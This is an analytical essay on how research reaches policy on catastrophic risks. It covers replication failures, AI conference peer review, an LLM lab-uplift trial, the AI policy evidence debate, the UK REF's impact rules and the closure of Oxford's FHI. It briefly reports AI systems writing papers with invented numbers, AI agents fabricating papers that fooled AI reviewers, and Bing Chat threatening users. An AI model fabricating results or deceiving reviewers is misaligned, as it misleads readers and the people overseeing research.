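The tax letters that Brazilian mayors heard about had already worked well in trials. Officials who deal with catastrophic risks are more likely to hear about a finding soon after it is written up. They then have to decide whether to use it at once or wait for other specialists to check it, though the policy window may close in the meantime.

A case from economics shows how an unchecked finding can influence policy debate. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that a country's annual growth falls by about two percentage points once its external debt reaches 60% of its yearly output, and roughly halves at higher levels. Supporters of austerity used the paper to argue for spending cuts while governments were still dealing with the 2008 financial crisis. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that other researchers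 who tried to reproduce the result found missing data and errors in the calculations. The corrected analysis showed no consistent relationship between debt and growth in rich countries.

The paper's effect on policy is less clear. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams repeat a claim that it helped justify a treaty requiring eurozone countries to keep their debt below 60% of output. But the European Union had already chosen that figure in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Governments that wanted to cut spending anyway may simply have found the paper convenient.

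The paper came out in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, but in its annual volume of conference papers, which don't go through the usual peer review. Reviewers might have missed the errors anyway, because they seldom have the time or data to redo an author's calculations.

### How much does peer review catch?

Researchers in several fields have tried to repeat findings that passed peer review. A large group of psychologists repeated 100 studies from three prestigious journals, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recount. Only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and the effects were about half as large. A cancer biology team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50 of the experiments, and found effects that were 85% smaller on average. A failed repeat doesn't prove that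 the original was wrong, since conditions may have differed. But an official who had waited for a journal to accept these papers would still have relied on many results that other researchers later failed to reproduce.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI researchers to register their predictions and methods before an experiment, use larger samples, and publish results that show no effect. All three practices would make both preprints and journal articles more trustworthy.

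Reviewers in AI also have a great deal to read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews, about four per paper. AI systems may soon write some of those submissions. The paper cites an evaluation of one system that runs experiments and writes them up by itself. Coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

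Automated reviewers may not catch such papers. In another experiment, AI agents fabricated papers without doing any research, and some AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. The agents were trying to deceive, and people still make the decisions at real conferences, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad papers those conferences accept.

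Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how peer review could deteriorate even if nobody wants it to. Authors in the model can write whatever is likely to get accepted or explore riskier questions, and reviewers can look for superficial signs of quality or check carefully. Let *x* be the share of authors who write for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. An author gains α + β*y* more by writing for acceptance than by exploring, and a reviewer gains γ + κ*x* more by skimming than by checking.

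Suppose α = −1 and β = 2. Writing for acceptance is then the better strategy only if more than half of all reviews are superficial. If γ = −1 and κ = 2.5, skimming is the better strategy only if more than 40% of authors write for acceptance. Below both thresholds, careful review and exploratory research support each other. Above both, superficial reviewers reward safe papers, the number of safe papers makes careful reviewing harder, and a small reform may not last. These numbers are invented, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to forecast the future of any particular conference. Their model explains how a conference could keep publishing thousands of papers while acceptance came to mean less.

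Access to the underlying work seems to help more than another opinion on the manuscript. In an audit of AI-written research that Liu and colleagues cite, auditors who had only the paper detected problems with 53.7% accuracy. With the files produced during the research, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The audit used specially constructed papers, so real cases might be easier or harder. Still, an official with a week to spare may learn more by asking a specialist to rerun a paper's analysis than by finding out which conference accepted the paper.

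### A slow trial of fast-changing models

Peer review is often only a small part of the delay. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, help beginners with laboratory work like that needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. A malicious beginner might try to make a biological weapon that way.

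They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

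The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

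Hong and colleagues released their results as a preprint on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended, so journal review didn't cause the delay. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, says that a team of four had to focus on the project for over a year. A rule that let policymakers use preprints would not have sped up the study.

Meanwhile, companies kept releasing better models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score. GPT-5, the best model available when the trial ended, scored 150.0. By the time the preprint appeared, six newer models had each outscored every model released before it.

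| Model | Release date | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |

Six is a generous count, because two pairs came out on the same day and some of the leads fall within the margin of error. The index also measures general ability, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better advice in a laboratory. On the other hand, for most of the trial participants used models even older than GPT-5, which was available to them only for the last two weeks.

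### What the trial can show about later models

The internet group's result should stay useful for longer than the comparison with AI. Experts used to disagree about how much a beginner could do without AI, and researchers can now use 6.6% as a baseline for future trials with similar tasks and participants.

The trial can't set an upper limit on what later models might do, and it doesn't rule out a large benefit even from the models it tested. An official would therefore be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "AI doesn't help." The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters to more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few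 people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks, using an analysis they chose after seeing how few people finished. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They warn readers not to treat this as a worst-case estimate, since models and users will improve.

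How well the result applies to newer models depends on why the AI group did so badly. If beginners failed because they lacked the manual skill that comes only from practice, improving the written advice would help little. But the models also gave bad advice, especially about which DNA fragments to use. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that incorrect advice was common. They also show that AI advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Correct advice doesn't guarantee success in the lab, but it removes one obstacle the participants faced.

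Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026, almost nine months after the preprint. A journal reviewer would probably not have read hundreds of pages of transcripts, so such checking may depend on releasing a study early and letting other specialists see its records.

AI seems to help beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In a 2026 study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on the computer tasks as those with only the internet. Predicting laboratory success from that study alone would have been badly wrong for mid-2025 models, but someone who relied only on the laboratory trial could miss how quickly one part of the problem was getting easier.

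### Decisions that come before the evidence

AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR's post, so they use whatever evidence they can get. Reflection, which developed the model Beam, asked a small number of beginners to plan how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Beam's users got lower scores, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Such a test might reveal an obvious danger, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

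OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not wait for the trial either. All three strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By then, models were beating most experts on written virology tests. The trial's disappointing result doesn't show that the companies were wrong to act. The trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit, and the companies could later relax any precaution that proved unnecessary.

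METR's post suggests running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests for each model in between. One trial can cover several models, and the first one cost only $1.9 million, so the main obstacle is finding people who can run them. Companies should also develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because building a good filter for dangerous requests takes months.

This schedule assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can do if it runs the model on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't add safeguards to those copies when a worrying result appears six months later. Models released this way need better evidence before release, even if that delays them.

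### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Legislators face the same problem over longer periods. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published an essay calling for AI policy to rest on scientific understanding. They thought a risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit heavily to dealing with it. They wrote about the subject again in *Science* in 2025, with three more authors.

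The 2024 essay's main recommendations are that policymakers and researchers list the ways AI could cause harm, study how much AI adds to each danger, list the possible policies, and work out which policy would suit which circumstances. This resembles the preparation that Kingdon's specialists do before a policy window opens. If it went well, a government could act quickly once the evidence arrived.

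Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that governments that wait for evidence may never get it. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence.

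Casper and colleagues base their solution on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them register a model, assess its risks or report serious incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

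They propose fifteen such measures, including a government institute for AI, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and reports on how companies monitor their models after release. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted only one, a national institute.

Both groups would demand good evidence before a government adopts a rule that is costly and hard to reverse, and both want AI systems to be registered and evaluated, and incidents to be reported. They differ over what to do now. Bommasani's group asked policymakers to invest in research on risks and to look into transparency requirements, while Casper and colleagues would legally require developers to produce the information.

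Casper and colleagues have the better argument where only companies have the evidence, because academic research cannot reveal an incident that a company has kept to itself. They are less convincing when they treat the burden of process rules as negligible. Registering a model may take little more than paperwork, but an independent risk assessment needs a reliable test, which Reuel and colleagues found was often missing. A bad assessment could also reassure officials who would have been more careful without it.

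Their distinction helps explain why the weak basis for the American compute threshold was tolerable. If the figure was too low, some companies filled in unnecessary forms. The same figure would have needed a far stronger basis if it had determined which models a company could release.

Casper and colleagues also accuse five of the essay's seventeen authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. The essay's website later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, though they don't determine whether the argument is right. Industry money is hard to avoid in this field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

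### When is waiting worth it?

A simple calculation shows why the cost of reversing a decision matters so much. Suppose a finding has a probability *p* of being right, and checking it would take *T* months. If it is right, a new rule would prevent harm worth *H* each month. If it is wrong, the rule would cost *C* each month until the government withdrew it, plus a one-off cost *K* that nobody could recover. Adopting the rule at once is better than waiting if

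*pHT* > (1 − *p*)(*CT* + *K*)

If a government can reverse a rule for free (*K* = 0), it should adopt the rule whenever the expected monthly benefit exceeds the expected monthly cost, however long the check would take. Suppose instead that *p* = 0.6, *H* = 10, *C* = 5 and *K* = 40. Acting early brings an expected net benefit of 4 a month, against an expected one-off loss of 16, so the government should act immediately only if checking would take more than four months.

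These numbers are invented too, and *p* is the hardest to estimate because the government hasn't yet checked the finding. The formula also treats the check as conclusive, but the failed replications in psychology show that it often isn't. *K* should include any loss of trust after a false alarm, which was Currie's worry about a young science. That loss could be large for researchers who have only one chance to persuade a sceptical government.

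A reassuring finding calls for the same caution as an alarming one. Suppose an official wants to use the laboratory trial to justify removing a safeguard against biological misuse. If the finding doesn't apply to newer models, removing the safeguard could cause irreversible harm through an outbreak. That decision might therefore need much stronger evidence than the preprint provides, even if the preprint is good enough for planning the next trial.

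### Ways to check a finding sooner

Some checks can happen before there is a finding. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants started work, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. This made it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards, and let readers see that the 1.4 figure came from a later analysis. Some journals also offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the question and method before the researchers collect data. That would suit a trial that takes a year to prepare, because the reviewers could work while the team recruited participants.

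Experts can also record their expectations in advance. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed about the trial had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, much higher than the real figures, so the trial clearly taught them something. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, they came closer to agreement about biological risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Since they saw both at once, it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from the results and how much from the forecasts. They also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. An official could use an estimate like that to decide beforehand what result would justify a new rule.

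Officials who can't judge a single preprint may do better with a review of many studies. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and published by the British government, collects research on the risks of advanced AI for policymakers. An interim version came out in 2024, the full report in January 2025, and another edition in 2026. Interim versions give officials something to use while specialists continue to argue. But a review can't include results from a trial that nobody has run, and it may soon be out of date if companies set new records every few weeks.

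*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the conference take on a similar role. NeurIPS has plenty of expertise, but writing a consensus statement would take time from people who are already struggling to review its submissions.

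## What happens when universities are rewarded for impact

If academics neglect policy work because universities don't reward it, a government can pay universities to do so. The UK has done this since 2014, when the Research Excellence Framework (REF) first graded universities on what their research had changed outside academia. Supporters hope that departments will value a researcher who spends months advising a ministry. Critics worry that researchers will choose work that pleases officials, or that universities will simply get better at claiming influence.

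### How the REF turns influence into money

Universities submit their work to the REF every seven or eight years, subject by subject. Expert panels grade the research, its impact, and the department's environment, which includes its strategy and its support for researchers. *Weighting of research impact confirmed for 2014 Research Excellence Framework* (2011), WiredGov's repost of the funding bodies' announcement, gives the first weights for these three parts. The University of Oxford's *REF 2021 Guidance and Framework* lists the weights for 2021, and REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) lists those for the coming exercise.

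| Element | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research outputs | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Impact | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Environment | 15% | 15% | 20% |

A department demonstrates its impact through case studies, each describing how some of its research changed something outside academia. REF 2029 (2025) requires two case studies from a department with 15 full-time researchers and six from one with 100. Departments pick their best examples, which don't have to be typical of their work. Panels of academics and people who use research judge how far the effect spread ("reach") and how much it mattered ("significance").

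Impact includes changes in policy, behaviour, awareness and understanding anywhere in the world, as well as preventing harm, but not effects on other scholars' research. For the 2029 exercise, the university must have produced the research between 2008 and 2028, and the effect must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028. A researcher can therefore get credit for a paper that officials ignored for over a decade, but not for a proposal that might be useful in 2035.

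The research must also have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the effect would not have happened or would have been much smaller. A case study that fails this test of counterfactual impact earns nothing. But panels judge a case study mainly on the university's own account. The university can list up to ten outside sources to back up its claims, and the REF team checks these sources only for some case studies or when a panel asks for an audit.

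Until 2021, the research behind a case study also had to be good enough for at least two stars out of four, the level for internationally recognised work. REF 2029 dropped this condition because it was burdensome and excluded valuable local research. A report that no journal would publish can now support a case study, as long as it meets the REF's definition of research. People who want research to inform decisions have reason to welcome the change.

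Only work graded three or four stars earns mainstream funding, according to Research England's *Data sources for mainstream quality-related research funding* (2022). Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3* outputs* (2025) reports that a four-star output earns four times as much as a three-star one. Research England (2026) announced £1,327 million of mainstream funding in England for 2026–27. If impact accounts for a quarter of that, matching its weight in 2021, about £330 million a year depends on case studies.

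In a simplified version of the funding formula, each case study counts as 4 if it gets four stars, 1 if it gets three and 0 if it gets fewer, and the average is multiplied by the number of staff. A department with 15 researchers and two three-star case studies gets 15 units of funding. If one case study rises to four stars, the department gets 37.5, and if both do, it gets 60. The real formula has other adjustments, but a department clearly has good reason to polish a case study.

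Universities are rewarded for impact only after a long delay. They must submit their case studies by 24 November 2028, and the results will affect funding from the 2030–31 academic year. A university whose research helped to change a law in early 2021 will therefore wait over nine years for any funding from it. The rules may also change in the meantime. The science minister paused preparations for REF 2029 in September 2025, and they resumed with revised weights.

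The funding bodies are also reviewing the four-to-one ratio, and some expect three-star work to lose its funding altogether. Robert Van de Noort, vice-chancellor of the University of Reading, told Times Higher Education that this might be unwise, because many outstanding case studies are based on three-star research. Four-star work is often too fundamental to have much practical effect.

### Three claims from Cambridge

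For the 2021 REF, Cambridge submitted a case study about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), under philosophy. The case study, *Existential Risk*, credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with getting governments and AI companies around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and take measures to reduce it. The word "lobbying" is awkward because the REF is supposed to reward the effects of research, and a researcher who persuades an MP over lunch may change policy without using anything from her papers. The university's public summary, also titled *Existential risk*, instead credits "CSER's work".

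Cambridge listed six publications and twelve sources of evidence, six of them testimonials. It said all six publications had passed peer review and so met the two-star condition. But the only place of publication it gave for one of them, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was a preprint server. Passing peer review also wouldn't prove that a publication was of two-star quality.

One claim is that the centre's research led to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest, and they can hold events and publish reports but can't make law. Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, co-wrote a 2018 paper that recommended setting one up. Researchers at the centre supervised the paper, then founded the group with members of both houses and hosted its secretariat for the first year.

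Oddly, the paper isn't one of the six publications on Cambridge's list. The closest is an article by Simon Beard about luck and fairness between generations, but founding a parliamentary group wouldn't obviously depend on that research.

The evidence for this claim is a testimonial from the group's coordinator, who said the group would not exist without the centre's research. Lord Bird, who became the group's co-chair and led a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, said much the same about the campaign and the draft bill. The coordinator and Lord Bird had both worked closely with the centre.

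The coordinator's statement is easy to believe, since the centre's researchers founded the group. But they might have done so without the paper, in which case the effect came from their organising. Bird's statement needs more checking because he could have got the idea from the law on future generations that Wales passed in 2015. His notes from before he joined the group in February 2019 might show whether he was already planning a bill. It would also help to know what the group changed. Cambridge says that the group advised civil servants and was mentioned in parliamentary debates, but doesn't name a government decision that changed as a result.

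Cambridge also claims "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, through two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's expert group. It cites no publication or testimonial for this claim. Its only source is a copy of the advice the centre sent, which shows that the centre tried to influence the Commission but not that it succeeded. Under the 2029 rules, sources should come from outside the university.

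Drafts of the White Paper from before and after the centre's submissions would be better evidence. If a passage changed as the centre had suggested, and nobody else had asked for the change, the claim would be fairly convincing. The official who wrote the passage could say whether it would have changed anyway.

The last of the three claims concerns OpenAI, which delayed publishing some of its results in early 2019. Cambridge says this followed a recommendation in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report written with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The report suggested that AI researchers might sometimes need to assess the risks before publishing. Of the three claims, this one has the clearest link to a listed publication, and the timing fits.

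But the testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, not from anyone at OpenAI. The Partnership is a coalition of AI organisations that later worked with the centre on publication norms. Some OpenAI staff also helped write the report, so it may have changed minds at OpenAI or recorded what some people there already thought. Internal messages from before the report came out, or an account by whoever decided on the delay, could help to settle this.

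Cambridge also points out that a House of Lords committee and an American government partnership cited the report, each in a footnote. These citations show some awareness of the report, but they don't support the claim about OpenAI.

Readers can't tell from the grades which of these claims the panel believed. REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* says the results are published for each submission as a whole, so a department's impact grade combines all its case studies.

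### Can anyone divide the credit for a policy?

Even complete records wouldn't always show whose research changed a policy. Suppose a ministry adopts a testing rule only because one university showed it was needed and another showed how to enforce it. Each can truthfully say the rule would not exist without its research. The REF lets both claim credit, which is fair, but anyone who added up the case studies would count the rule twice.

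The opposite problem arises if two groups send the Commission the same good advice and either letter alone would have changed the White Paper. A strict counterfactual test then gives neither group credit, even though together they made a difference. A funder might accept this result because it encourages researchers to look for advice that officials aren't already getting. But it also penalizes researchers who independently give the same advice.

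Witnesses could give more useful evidence if they estimated the probability that a change would have happened anyway. Suppose Parliament had a 30% chance of getting a future generations group without the centre. The centre then raised that chance by 70 percentage points. A real estimate would be rough, but asking for one would make a witness think about what else might have happened.

The REF counts a reduction in catastrophic risk as impact, but a panel can see only the steps that might lead to it, such as a new parliamentary group or a delayed publication, so universities have an incentive to present activity as impact. Cambridge listed researchers' attendance at invitation-only policy events as an example of policy impact and cited web pages about the events as evidence. Attending an event doesn't itself change policy, though a conversation there may have changed someone's mind.

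### What the centre learned from its own policy work

Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, studied how people at the centre try to influence policy. They surveyed nine of the centre's experts, interviewed six and held a two-hour focus group with 26. They also spoke briefly to a policymaker and a knowledge broker. They describe six routes to influence:

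- answering a call for evidence on AI from the House of Lords
- drafting a bill and finding parliamentarians to support it
- helping international organisations set up ways to look for future risks
- founding an all-party parliamentary group
- advising the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government
- running a workshop for people involved in the Biological Weapons Convention

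Much of this work is closer to campaigning or event management than to research. Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend that anyone founding a parliamentary group write a short paper, build a database of useful politicians and adapt a standard message to each politician's interests. They suggest following a script for a meeting at the Cabinet Office. At the biological weapons workshop, each participant spoke for five minutes, and the organisers then drafted versions of their report for different audiences.

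All six examples were successes, and the interviewers asked why each had worked. Researchers whose advice officials ignored may also have kept a database and followed a script. Without failures for comparison, nobody can tell which steps led to success.

Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that policy work takes time away from research, that officials may never use the advice, and that its effects can be hard to trace or claim credit for. Applications for jobs and fellowships usually have a section for peer-reviewed publications but none for policy work. This suggests that the REF often rewards the university but not the researcher. Cambridge can earn money from a researcher's influence on Parliament, but her next job application may have no section for it. Her new employer can't use the old research in a case study either, because the REF credits its impact to the university where she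 did it.

Researchers can still benefit from policy work by turning some of it into papers, meeting possible collaborators, getting paid consulting work and finding out which questions officials care about. Rios Rojas and colleagues also recommend that universities count policy experience when they hire, which would deal with the problem more directly than another change to the REF.

The centre seems to have kept better records of its activities than of their results. One recommendation is to add a column for the latest status or final outcome to its spreadsheet of policy engagements. Another is to work out how advocacy differs from lobbying, and when the centre should do either. A checklist for researchers rightly includes the question of what would have happened without their engagement, but they are meant to consider it after the work is over, when it is too late to write down any predictions.

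The same checklist covers whether researchers show politicians that a recommendation won't lose them votes, whether their account of the research appeals to readers' emotions, and whether they explain the uncertainties and weaknesses. An advocate would consider all of this sensible, but Van der Vossen, who thinks scholars should stay out of politics, would have reason to worry about a researcher who starts looking for findings that won't lose votes.

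### The risk of pleasing the government

Matthew Flinders, a political scientist at the University of Sheffield, once served as a national "Impact Champion" for the UK's main funder of social science. But in *Impotence Through Relevance* (2024), he similarly argues that academics may give up some of their independence in return for funding and access to officials. Politicians and their officials increasingly decide which problems receive research money, and universities generally treat work with government as the best material for a case study. An academic who helps the government do what it already wanted can therefore look highly influential, while someone who questions the policy itself might matter more in the long run but have nothing to put in a case study.

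The REF's reliance on testimonials makes this more plausible. A university that wants a letter from a ministry in 2028 has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A researcher who shows that the ministry's safety tests for AI are useless may do the public a great service, but the ministry is unlikely to write her a testimonial.

Flinders calls his argument provocative and presents it as a warning about a risk. He accepts that academics can work with officials and remain critical, and he doesn't want them to withdraw from public life. He also sees the demand for impact as an opportunity for political scientists to promote a broader idea of relevance that includes critical thinking.

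He cites a comparative study by Marleen Brans and Arco Timmermans, which found that 80% of political scientists in Europe advise on policy, and he suggests that incentives might explain this. But the figure doesn't show that advising makes academics less critical, or that they advise because their universities get money for it.

The Cambridge case doesn't fit his warning very well. The centre's researchers were trying to get Parliament to pay attention to future generations, which ministers had not already made a priority. They did seek access to people in power, as he describes. The case also shows that an outside group can use that access to promote its own agenda. A critic might worry about that too, since voters had no say in what the centre lobbied for, and one of its three founders was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

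### Is paying for impact still worthwhile?

Supporters of the REF can say that counting only publications discourages policy work, because a department then loses money whenever a good researcher spends a year helping a regulator. Paying for impact offsets part of that loss and makes universities account for public money in terms that taxpayers can understand.

The scheme also leaves plenty of room for other work. Three quarters of the grade depends on research and its environment, and a department with 100 researchers needs only six case studies, so most of its staff could ignore policy without harming the department. Research stays eligible for a long period, which protects scholars whose work takes years to find a use. The definition of impact is broad enough that a department can claim credit for helping the public understand what is wrong with a government's policy, although a change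 in public understanding may be harder to prove than a meeting with a minister.

This should reassure anyone who fears that the REF will turn every academic into a government consultant. It is less reassuring for research on catastrophic risks, because few people specialise in the subject. Two case studies could take up much of the time of a group of ten researchers.

Some of the evidence about the REF's effects comes from the people who run it. REF 2029 says that since 2014 universities have increasingly shown how good research benefits society. That could mean research has become more useful, or that universities have learned to write better case studies. Because universities choose which case studies to submit, these can show that research sometimes changes policy, but not how often.

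The funding bodies began reviewing the whole system in 2021 and consulted universities widely. Universities were mainly concerned about whether the results were robust, how the exercise affected research culture, and how much paperwork it created. The funding bodies kept the weight of impact at 25% and moved five percentage points of weight from outputs to environment. They also learned that some departments had held back potentially excellent case studies centred on working closely with the public or other partners, because they weren't specifically asked about that work on the form. The funding bodies now explicitly invite such accounts in their guidance. This suggests that the form had influenced which achievements universities reported, even if it hadn't changed what researchers did.

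Any effect the payments had on researchers' behaviour is hard to detect, because every British university faced them at the same time. One possible test would use the rules on how many case studies a department must submit. A department with 19.9 full-time researchers must submit two, while one with 20 must submit three. If the requirement encourages policy work, departments just above the threshold should do more of it than those just below, unless departments adjust their staff numbers to avoid the extra case study.

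To test Flinders's warning, someone could remove the universities' names from a random sample of policy case studies and ask readers whether each piece of research supported or challenged the government's position at the time. If nearly all of it supported the government, the readers could then judge a sample of the same departments' other research. A large difference would suggest that the universities were leaving out research that challenged the government, or that such research rarely had any influence to report.

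## University centres, independent institutes and directed programmes

The REF pays universities for influencing policy, but it doesn't help them hire or accept grants faster. A group that studies catastrophic risks can work inside a university, become an independent institute or join a government. It can also take money from a programme whose director wants a particular result. Its choice affects who picks the questions, who judges the work, how quickly it can hire, and who can argue publicly for or against a policy.

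### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. The institute lasted almost nineteen years. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which he admits is neither unbiased nor complete.

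At first, FHI had little control over its own agenda. It had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and one of its main projects was a study of human enhancement for the European Union. Staff tried to deliver what the grant required while keeping some time for questions they thought more important. Faculty members sat on the panels that appointed researchers, so candidates needed work that other academics would recognise. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg thinks it may have written a fair number of its early publications mainly to satisfy grants. Later, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers were creating a new risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

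This changed after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, with few conditions. FHI grew to about 40 staff, who had no teaching duties and could largely choose their own questions. They felt less and less pressure to publish in journals.

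The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, still valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", according to a former assistant director quoted in Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). FHI had also become larger than the faculty, and most of its staff weren't philosophers.

The faculty also controlled hiring. According to Sandberg, FHI could rarely appoint a senior researcher from outside philosophy. It left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to process new appointments and later stopped appointments altogether. Sandberg also describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about fifteen hours of work, which is far too much for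 a small grant but not enough to cripple an institute.

Delay did more damage during the pandemic. In early 2020, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to produce worldwide forecasts that could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Ough reports that accepting it through the university would have been too difficult, partly because the project needed outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Governments might have ignored the forecasts, but a group that could sign contracts within a week could at least have made them.

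In 2020, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Researchers left, and by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

### Why did Oxford close it?

The university has said little about why it closed FHI. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It told a student newspaper that the decision was difficult and thanked the researchers, according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. It did not say in either statement what was wrong with the existing structure.

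Bostrom told Ough that the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it. In January 2023, racist remarks that Bostrom had emailed to a discussion list in 1996 became public, and he apologised. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, it also said the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The freeze began more than two years before the email resurfaced, so the email can't explain it, but it may have left FHI with fewer allies when the institute needed rescuing.

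Former staff blame the faculty for the breakdown, but several also blame FHI. Sandberg says the institute put too little effort into university politics and repeatedly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill.

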